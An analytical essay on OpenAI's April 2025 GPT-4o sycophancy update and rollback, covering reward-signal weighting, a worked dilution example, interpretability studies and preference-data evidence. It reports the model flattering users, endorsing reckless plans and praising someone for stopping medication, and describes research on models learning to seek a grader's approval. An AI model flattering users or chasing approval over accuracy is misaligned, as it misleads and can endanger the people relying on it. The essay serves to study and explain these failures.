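# The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025 and whether it was an organizational accident

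## What happened in April 2025 and how ChatGPT models are updated

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default language model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, praised weak ideas and backed reckless decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had made several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, and that together they had probably made the model more flattering. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted that result. The update looks at first like an "organizational accident", a term that researchers who study industrial disasters use for harm that grows out of decisions at several levels of an organization and that no one person's error explains.

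### What users saw

According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), one user mocked ChatGPT's new manner by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". ChatGPT gave stronger praise to a Reddit user's plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced the reply, which ran to several paragraphs and included the verdict "It's not just smart — it's genius." The user said ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000 in the plan.

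Other, more serious exchanges were about stopping medication. CNN (2025) reported that a user wrote "I've stopped my meds and have undergone my own spiritual awakening journey", and that ChatGPT replied "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Gerken's BBC article, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, traced the story to a Reddit post; OpenAI declined to comment on the case. A similar exchange was about a person who had quit medication and left their family over radio signals coming through the walls. VentureBeat (2025) identified it as an example prompt that a commentary account on X had written to test the model. ChatGPT's reply ("I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully") was still bad, but no real patient received it. Some later summaries omit that the prompt was a test, including Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which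 lists the exchange as something a user claimed.

A single screenshot is weak evidence. People post the worst replies they get, and a user can change ChatGPT's tone with custom instructions that the screenshot does not show. The general pattern is much better supported because OpenAI confirmed it, saying the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI has not said what share of that weekend's conversations included such replies.

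### What counts as sycophancy

AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for correction or doubt. A chatbot is not sycophantic when it agrees with a correct statement or stays courteous while correcting a mistake.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 6 and the model agrees, the agreement is genuine. Agreeing that 18 − 12 = 5 is sycophantic, provided that the model gets the answer right when nobody has suggested a wrong one. Without that condition, the test would count ignorance as sycophancy. Praise such as "You are brilliant" counts as sycophantic whether the model's answer is right or wrong. In experiments on open models from the Qwen and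 Llama families, the researchers could raise or lower one of these behaviours by adjusting the model's internal activity, with little effect on the others. Reducing a model's false agreement may therefore not stop it from flattering users.

That scheme needs a right answer to compare with, and most of the April exchanges, such as the one about whether a soggy cereal cafe has potential, had none. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposed a broader test. A reply counts as sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny, due caution or completeness. Politeness and warmth do not meet the last condition by themselves. If ChatGPT had told the user who stopped taking medication that it was good to hear they felt better, and had then asked whether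 their doctor knew, the reply would have been both warm and useful. A reply that stops at "I am so proud of you" meets all three conditions.

Some cases are hard to classify. CNN described a user who claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the cost of three cows and two cats. ChatGPT reassured the user that this was not "wrong", only "revealing". The user was plainly joking, and playing along with a joke is not obviously dishonest. Li and colleagues have tried their test on only 48 examples, and careful readers could easily disagree about this case.

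The April model violated OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, which already told them not to be sycophantic. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the Spec's guidance that a model asked for criticism should be "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

### How an update is made

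A ChatGPT model starts as a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. A base model makes a poor assistant, so OpenAI trains it further to become a useful one, a process called post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's long statement on the episode, describes two stages of this process.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses to a prompt, and each response receives a score, called a reward signal. Training then adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely.

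OpenAI uses several reward signals at once. It lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the resulting model. If encouraging answers score well on enough prompts, the model acquires a disposition, a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations, even if nobody writes an instruction such as "be encouraging about business plans". The tendency can appear on prompts that never came up in training.

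By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in ChatGPT a year earlier. Each included multiple changes. Teams often make many minor adjustments to the training process and test them independently, then the company combines them into a single model and reviews it as a whole. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that for the April update, engineers built many candidate models from slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations.

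The review has several parts. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts before real users see it. Safety evaluations mostly look for direct harm that a malicious user could do with the model. In hands-on sessions, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels to use. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. In April, OpenAI released the winning candidate, which staff called HH, because users in the A/B test had responded well to it, although some of the hands-on testers had misgivings.

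OpenAI has said that the candidate changes were meant to improve, among other things, the use of user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data. The feedback change included an additional reward signal computed from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Memory lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

ChatGPT's behaviour depends partly on its system prompt, a block of instructions that OpenAI places before every conversation. Staff can rewrite the prompt without retraining the model, which is why they changed it first when the complaints came in.

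### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. In that day's release notes, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better timing in saving memories, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". It did not mention thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the notes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

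Users began complaining right away. Staff monitored early usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as they had expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. Altman wrote on X the same night that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

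Exactly what the new prompt fixed is somewhat unclear. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote the next day that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison then obtained leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the change. The earlier copy included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI had not confirmed removing that line when Willison wrote about it, and in its long statement the company mentioned the system prompt only as a remedy. Some of the flattery may therefore have come from one careless instruction rather than from training, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

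The rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours, which OpenAI said was necessary to keep the service stable. On Tuesday 29 April, Altman announced that all free users were back on the earlier version and that paying users would probably follow later that day. That version dated from late March, and Altman's phrase "last couple of updates" also covered it. OpenAI published a short explanation that Tuesday and a longer one on Friday 2 May.

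The short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also gives the figure usually cited for the scale of the episode, 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. That figure counts everyone who used ChatGPT in a week, and OpenAI did not say in either statement how many of them had used the April version. It was the default model for about four days, though, so it must have reached a large share of them.

### Where the facts come from

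In one line of a post on 29 April, OpenAI attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not allowing for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison called that post "relatively thin". Three days later OpenAI published a long statement in which it described post-training, listed the changes and admitted that it had launched despite its testers' doubts. This statement reminded Willison of "a good outage postmortem", the kind of report that engineers write after a service goes down. The two texts seem to conflict over the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the first, OpenAI said that it normally uses these clicks to shape its models. In the second, it presented the reward signal built from them as new in this update. Both can be true if the company had previously used the clicks in some other way, but it did not explain this in either text.

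Almost everything publicly known about the training comes from OpenAI's own account, which was tentative. OpenAI called its claim that the changes combined to cause the problem an "early assessment" and said the added feedback signal had "likely" amplified the shift. Four former US government technologists pointed out in the July 2025 Georgetown brief that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification of them.

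The other main source is Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting from November 2025. They and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs. The internal name HH comes from this reporting. Four employees told the reporters that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to HH, and three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

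The two accounts agree on the outline of events but differ on the cause. OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that did harm in combination. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the teams who examined HH that Monday found a single cause, which was that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users had liked. If that is the whole explanation, the update looks more like a single training error than an accident with many interacting causes.

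### The idea of an organizational accident

In *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist Reason (1998) divided accidents into two kinds. In an individual accident, such as a fall from a ladder, the person who makes the mistake is often the one who gets hurt. An organizational accident happens to a whole system. It has multiple causes involving many people at different levels of a company, and it can do great damage to people who had no part in it. These systems have layers of defence, so a single failure should not cause harm. Reason pictured the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes where the defences are weak. Some holes open briefly when an operator makes a mistake. Others, which Reason called latent conditions, form when a designer or manager fails to anticipate some situation, and they can lie dormant for years. An accident happens when the holes in all the layers line up.

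While training GPT-2, an earlier model, OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign on the reward function from plus to minus, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI. OpenAI's account of April 2025 describes no such one-character error. The company says that each change had passed its own test, that the combined model passed several layers of review, and that it had no deployment test for sycophancy. The missing test is a fair example of a latent condition.

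The sycophantic update fits Reason's model of organizational accidents less well in other respects. Reason's accidents are obvious events, such as explosions or sinkings. Sycophancy is a disposition that was spread over millions of conversations, many of them harmless, and the users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI's intentions also make the update hard to classify. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines an AI accident as harm from unintentional failure, despite the developer's good intentions and reasonable safety practices. OpenAI did not intend to release a sycophantic model, but it did intend to release one that users would like, and its own testers had told it that something was off.

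*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies research on disasters to AI companies and contrasts two explanations of how people come to make dangerous decisions. In one, an "amoral calculator" knows the danger and accepts it for the benefit. In the other, competent people sincerely believe their choice is safe because the information they get from their organization supports it. Calling the April update an organizational accident mostly assumes the second explanation. It remains to be asked in what sense an unwanted disposition can be an organizational accident, and whether that explains everything that happened or some of it was a choice.

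## How combining reward signals can produce flattery

The April update can be called an accident of combination only if training changes that do little harm alone can do a lot of harm together. OpenAI tentatively made this claim on 2 May, writing that each change had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal had probably added to the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

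OpenAI has not said what the primary signal measures, how much weight it carried or how much of that weight it lost, so outsiders cannot check the claim directly. But the standard theory of this kind of training is simple enough to work through by hand, so they can judge whether the claim is plausible.

### The reward formula

Suppose a user sends a prompt x, and the model could give various answers y. Each reward signal, numbered i, gives an answer the score rᵢ(x, y). Engineers attach a weight wᵢ to each signal, and the total reward R is the weighted sum:

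R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

If training only maximised R, the model would end up always giving the top-scoring answer, even if that answer were gibberish that happened to fool one of the signals. Engineers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the one they started with. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and multiply it by a number b. The model that does best on reward minus penalty gives the answer y with probability

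p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / b) / Z(x)

Here p₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave answer y to prompt x, exp is the exponential function, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. When b is small, the penalty is weak, so even modest differences in reward change the model's probabilities a lot.

Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Let L be a candid answer's lead over a flattering one, meaning its total reward minus the flattering answer's. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(−L / b). Each time the lead shrinks by b, the odds of flattery after training grow by a factor of about 2.7.

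Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same formula to work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model agree more with false beliefs. Light training does this when the starting model's agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than its correcting ones. With heavy training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores may be enough to increase agreement, even if the correcting answers have the higher average. Shapira and colleagues also showed that the effect nearly vanishes if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, because the formula only makes existing answers more or less common.

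### How a new signal dilutes an old one

Now suppose that the weights must add up to 1. A new signal takes a share u of the total, which leaves 1 − u for the old mix. If candour led by L under the old mix and leads by d under the new signal alone, its lead becomes

(1 − u)L + ud

Suppose the existing signals favour candour over flattery by L = 0.40, and a new signal gets a weight of u = 0.25 (both values are invented). If the new signal favours flattery by 0.40 (d = −0.40), candour's overall lead falls to 0.20. If it favours neither (d = 0), the lead still falls, to 0.30. A signal with no bias towards flattery can therefore weaken the check on it by taking weight from the existing signals. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly warned that new signals can undo old fixes.

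We don't know whether OpenAI holds its total weight fixed. If it doesn't, adding a neutral signal leaves the lead, L, unchanged. But the larger total reward may pull the model too far from its starting point, and if engineers raise b to prevent that, L / b shrinks, which has the same effect as dilution.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks for an opinion of a weak business plan, and the starting model is equally likely to give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer earns 0.40 more total reward, and b = 0.05. After training, the odds of a candid answer over a flattering one are exp(8), or about 2,981 to 1. Three teams then propose changes that happen to reduce this reward gap, A by 0.20, B by 0.15 and C by 0.10.

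| Changes applied | Candour's lead | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.03% |
| A | 0.20 | 1.8% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.7% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25% |
| B and C | 0.15 | 4.7% |
| A and C | 0.10 | 12% |
| A and B | 0.05 | 27% |
| A, B and C | −0.05 | 73% |

Each team could truthfully report that its change left the model candid at least 98% of the time, but together the changes produce a model that flatters in almost three out of four answers.

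The changes did not interact, because each one cuts the lead by the same amount whichever others are present. (Real dilution is slightly messier, since each new signal also takes weight from the other new ones.) The percentages jump because the formula converts a lead into a probability along an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat when one answer dominates and steep when the two are close. Change C adds about a fifth of a percentage point when a team applies it alone and 46 points when it comes last. So OpenAI may be right that the harm appeared only in combination, even if the update had none of the hidden interactions between parts that the sociologist Charles Perrow regarded as a source of accidents.

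Testing reward changes one at a time is a poor guard against flattery that arises from their combination. With k possible changes there are 2ᵏ combinations, so ten changes give 1,024, and testing each change alone covers only ten of them. Each further combination requires another training run, so nobody will test them all.

A better measurement would have helped more than extra runs. On a test of 200 prompts like this one, change C alone would most likely produce no flattering answers or just one, which any team would call a pass, even though the change had multiplied the odds of flattery by more than seven. A team can detect such a shift by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed flattering answer and a fixed candid one. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) scored sycophancy this way. On that scale the example starts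 at −8, the three changes add 4, 3 and 2, and the total of +1 correctly predicts that the combined model flatters 73% of the time. If a combined model flattered much more than the sum of its separate changes predicted, that would be evidence that the changes truly interact.

OpenAI also tested the combined model before launch, but its deployment tests included no set of prompts that invited flattery. Any such set would have made a flattery rate like the one in the example obvious.

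### How far real training follows the formula

Shapira and colleagues point out that the formula assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks. They also tested its predictions on real reward models, the programs that learn from human comparisons to score answers. For each prompt in which a user suggested something false, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. They then sampled several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others. This supports the basic mechanism, although selecting from a batch of answers is a gentler process than retraining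 a model.

The person who clicks thumbs-up on an answer also wrote the prompt, which may not be true of the raters who supply the data behind most reward models. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this makes the reward more sycophantic, because a user with a mistaken belief will tend to favour answers that agree with it, whereas an independent rater may not hold the belief. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already made much the same guess, according to *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025).

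Meta has published something close to a controlled experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to the predicted chance that a user would react to an answer with a heart emoji. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live trial, heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight on hearts and by 28% with the larger one. Helpfulness scores fell more with the larger weight, while safety scores fell by a similar amount with both. Han and colleagues explained that optimising for hearts left less optimisation for everything else. With the larger weight on hearts, helpfulness made up 54% of the total weight, down from 70%.

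The model's tone also became "more positive and bubbly", and with too much optimisation it began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!". The hearts signal also had a known bias against refusals, because users rarely reward them, even when they are proper. Han and colleagues tried filtering the data, which barely helped, so they relied on the safety signal to counteract the bias. OpenAI described the same arrangement, in which one signal restrains another's bias. This works only while the restraining signal has enough influence. None of Meta's three signals measures sycophancy, so the experiment is stronger evidence for OpenAI's claim that adding signals can weaken a restraining one than for its claim that this can produce flattery.

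Lambert, a post-training researcher, offered a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI had probably trained a reward model to predict users' clicks and this proved too easy to over-optimise. When there are several rewards, Lambert wrote, reinforcement learning "will always hillclimb on the simplest one". The formula does not support "always", because a signal's influence there depends on its weight and on how much its scores vary between answers. But real training stops well short of the ideal solution, and by then the model may have learned mainly what was easy to learn. Praise is easier to learn than finding the flaw in a business plan, because praise fits almost any answer while each plan takes different work.

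### Rival and partial causes

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported a single cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, which corresponds to one wᵢ being too large. Cutting candour's lead by 0.45 in one step gives the same 73% as three smaller cuts. Even if three changes had contributed, a team looking for one cause would naturally settle on the largest. The two accounts may therefore be closer than they look, differing mainly in how much the other changes mattered.

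Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, gave a different explanation in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. According to Georgetown Law, she said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. On this account, the signal itself was flawed, whatever its weight. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, but not why or whether they still liked it a week later. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which is consistent with Jang's explanation. If she is right, giving the signal less weight would reduce the flattery but also discard useful information, such as the complaints behind most thumbs-down clicks.

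Aidan McLaughlin's explanation, a system message with unintended effects, involves no training. The system prompt is part of x in the formula, so changing it changes the answers without changing any weights. Willison first blamed the line about matching the user's vibe but later added that OpenAI had confirmed it was not the cause, and that other observers had seen it in the prompt long before April. That line was therefore probably not the cause, but the rest of the message could have been, or an old instruction could have had a stronger effect on a newly trained model. Models differ a lot in how strongly instructions affect their sycophancy. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compares 13 open models instructed to play characters of varying agreeableness. Agreeable characters made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B notably more sycophantic, with a weaker effect on OpenAI's own GPT-OSS 20B.

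Memory is a weaker explanation. OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy "in some cases" but had no evidence of a broad effect. Mowshowitz expected memory to at least make flattery more effective, because information about a user makes it easier to predict what will please them. Lambert noted that the effect is very hard to test before launch because testers would have to invent users with realistic histories.

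OpenAI had also adjusted the default personality to make it feel "more intuitive and effective", and that change could have done harm even without user feedback. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports experiments on models fine-tuned for warmth. In one analysis, a user's stated belief affected the odds of a wrong answer about 25% more in the warm models.

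Some of the flattery predated the April update, since Altman's complaint also covered the late-March version, known inside OpenAI as GG. If the thumbs signal was new in April, as OpenAI said, it cannot explain the flattery in March. According to the news site The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said that ChatGPT had been trained to flatter on purpose, because users reacted badly to honest analyses of their personality. This is one person's recollection, but such training would have made the model less candid before the April changes, so less was needed to make it sycophantic. In the worked example, if the starting lead were 0.30 instead of 0.40, changes A and C alone would produce an even split.

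### What would settle it

Engineers usually choose between such explanations by running an ablation, in which they retrain the model with one ingredient missing and see what changes. If too much weight on liked exchanges was the whole cause, only removing the thumbs signal would stop the flattery. If several changes combined to cause it, removing any one of them would reduce it. In the worked example, leaving out A, B or C reduces flattery from 73% to 4.7%, 12% or 27% respectively.

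OpenAI could test the system-message theory without retraining by running both the old and new models with both the old and new prompts. Comparing conversations with memory on and off would test the memory theory. To find out which stage of training introduced the flattery, OpenAI could measure sycophancy after each one, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does for other models. That paper tests whether a model abandons an answer when the user objects, adopts the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image.

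No ablation of the April model appears to be public, but OpenAI has published a similar analysis of another behaviour. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Staff compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creatures, and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the creature versions in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Comparing outputs with and without flattery in the same way would show which of the April reward signals favoured it and by how much. Flattery is harder to detect than the word "goblin", but a classifier could do it reasonably well.

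### A habit, a disposition or a goal

The training may have left only a surface habit in the model, such as overusing certain phrases, as with the goblins. A deeper effect would be a disposition, which shows up in many kinds of situation. The deepest would be a goal of winning approval. A model with that goal would estimate what the person or program judging it would rate highly and choose its answer accordingly, so its behaviour would change whenever the estimate did.

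The April model's sycophancy was more than a verbal habit. It praised a novelty business, congratulated someone for stopping medication and, by OpenAI's account, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. These replies have little vocabulary in common. The goblin case also makes it unsurprising that a rewarded behaviour would spread widely. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy personality, but as creature words became more common under that personality during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI suspects a loop in which a model's outputs, including its tics, were later used as training data.

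The emergency change to the system prompt on Sunday 27 April is a natural experiment that gives weak evidence about what training had put into the model. The replacement text that Willison published told ChatGPT to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". McLaughlin called the fix an "antidote", and OpenAI said it had made the change "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". Neither gave figures, and OpenAI's phrase describes the purpose of the patch as much as its result. The company began a full rollback the next day, so it evidently did not consider the patch sufficient. One would expect partial success if training had given the model a disposition to flatter that instructions could only counteract. In the worked example, an instruction that restored 0.15 of candour's lead would reduce flattery from 73% to about 12% without changing the model itself. But a model that had approval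 as its goal would probably comply too, if it had learned that following instructions earns approval. The patch is therefore evidence against a fixed verbal habit, but it does little to show whether the model had a disposition or a goal.

Researchers have tried to answer such questions by looking inside models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers average the activations for sycophantic answers and subtract the average for honest ones to get a "direction" associated with sycophancy. They can then add or subtract that direction while the model runs, a technique called steering, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In 2025 a team working with Anthropic automated much of this process and called the resulting directions persona vectors. According to Kelkar and colleagues, the team's method starts from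 a description of a trait, generates contrasting answers and extracts a direction that can be used to monitor and control the trait.

Such a direction shows that a trait can be controlled from inside the model, but sycophancy seems to have several directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that they could steer false agreement and praise separately. They also measured how similar the directions were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In one Qwen model, false agreement and genuine agreement were nearly identical in the early layers (about 0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (about 0.07). Praise stayed below 0.2 against both throughout. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. The two directions were close in a Gemma model (0.84), but in a Llama model a direction found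 for one kind worked much less well on the other.

Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy by steering models with ready-made directions for characters such as a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, which were nearly unrelated to the sycophancy direction. On average, these character directions achieved 68% of the sycophancy direction's effect in one model and 98% in another, although random directions also had some effect in the second model. Steering towards agreeable characters did not reliably make either model more sycophantic. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, studied a Llama model that would agree both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Steering it away from agreement cut this sort of compliance by 89%, but also made it 14% less likely to affirm well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round.

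These results make a single inner drive to please seem less likely, at least in the models studied. Some of the mechanisms appear quite simple. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identifies a small set of attention heads that carry the user's stated opinion to the point where the model looks up its answer. Attention heads are components that move information between parts of a text. Disabling this set greatly reduced sycophantic agreement and left accuracy largely intact. A model could have such a mechanism without having any goal. The evidence isn't decisive, though, because a system that did aim at approval might well use separate mechanisms for agreeing and for paying compliments. All the experiments used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none examined the April GPT-4o.

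*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares several directions in a model's internal representations that make it abandon its answer when a user objects. The most effective direction came from a version of the model that had not yet gone through preference training. The model therefore had an internal direction for this tendency before preference training could reward it. This is consistent with the formula, in which reward makes existing answers more common rather than creating new ones.

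*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct test for a model's goal. The researchers train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learns that its grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the alternative, and the other learns the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes its grader prefers, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To validate the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. When they applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, the tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on.

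Højmark and colleagues' results show that reinforcement learning can produce something like a goal of winning approval, but o3's training was aimed at capabilities, and the approval was a grader's, not a user's. No comparable test of the April GPT-4o has appeared. Its public behaviour weakly suggests that it did not have such a goal. A model skilfully pursuing each user's approval should have noticed when a user was mocking it, but GPT-4o told the person who asked about a soggy cereal cafe that the idea had potential.

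## Whether user approval favours flattery

OpenAI's explanation depends on the claim that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". If ChatGPT's users rewarded candour as readily as praise, the thumbs signal could still have diluted the older signals, but it would not itself have pushed the model towards flattery. Researchers have measured the preference for agreeable responses since 2023 and found that it exists but varies with who gives the rating, what the conversation is about and whether the user was right.

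### The early evidence

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often analysed it as that poet's work, even though they could identify the real poet when asked.

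All five assistants had learned partly from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined some of it. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped. The effects were small, with no feature changing an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

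They then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. The test was tough because each sycophantic answer was the one another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. But the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the corrections did not threaten their pride.

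Optimising for approval had mixed effects. When the researchers generated up to 32 answers and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, two kinds of sycophancy fell. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased, but some sycophancy was present before that stage began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saved versions of models from five open families. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version. This suggests that post-training contributes to the behaviour, but post-training includes imitating written examples as well as optimising for reward, so approval may not be the whole cause.

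### When the user was right

Matching a user's beliefs is a fault only when the beliefs are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study from October, therefore assessed the user's claim before assessing the answer. A language model labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

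They applied this to three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, a public website, users vote between answers that usually come from two different models. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, recruited to capture diverse values. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, equally agreeable, or less agreeable.

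| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was harmless because it appeared when users made valid factual claims, and agreeing with them was right. In those cases, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment.

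If human feedback taught flattery simply because people like it, the gap should persist when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it shrank to 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and turned slightly negative in Community Alignment, at −2.3, but was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report gaps only for groups of more than 100 comparisons. In a group near that minimum, chance could move the gap by 10 to 13 points either way. The Chatbot Arena gap would still be clearly positive, but the Community Alignment gap could easily be zero.

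These results complicate the simple story but fit the April update rather well. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like ChatGPT's users, since they are volunteers judging answers to their own questions. Their preference for agreeable answers rose with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The contrast fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people judge more leniently when the mistaken belief is their own, but it isn't a clean test, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

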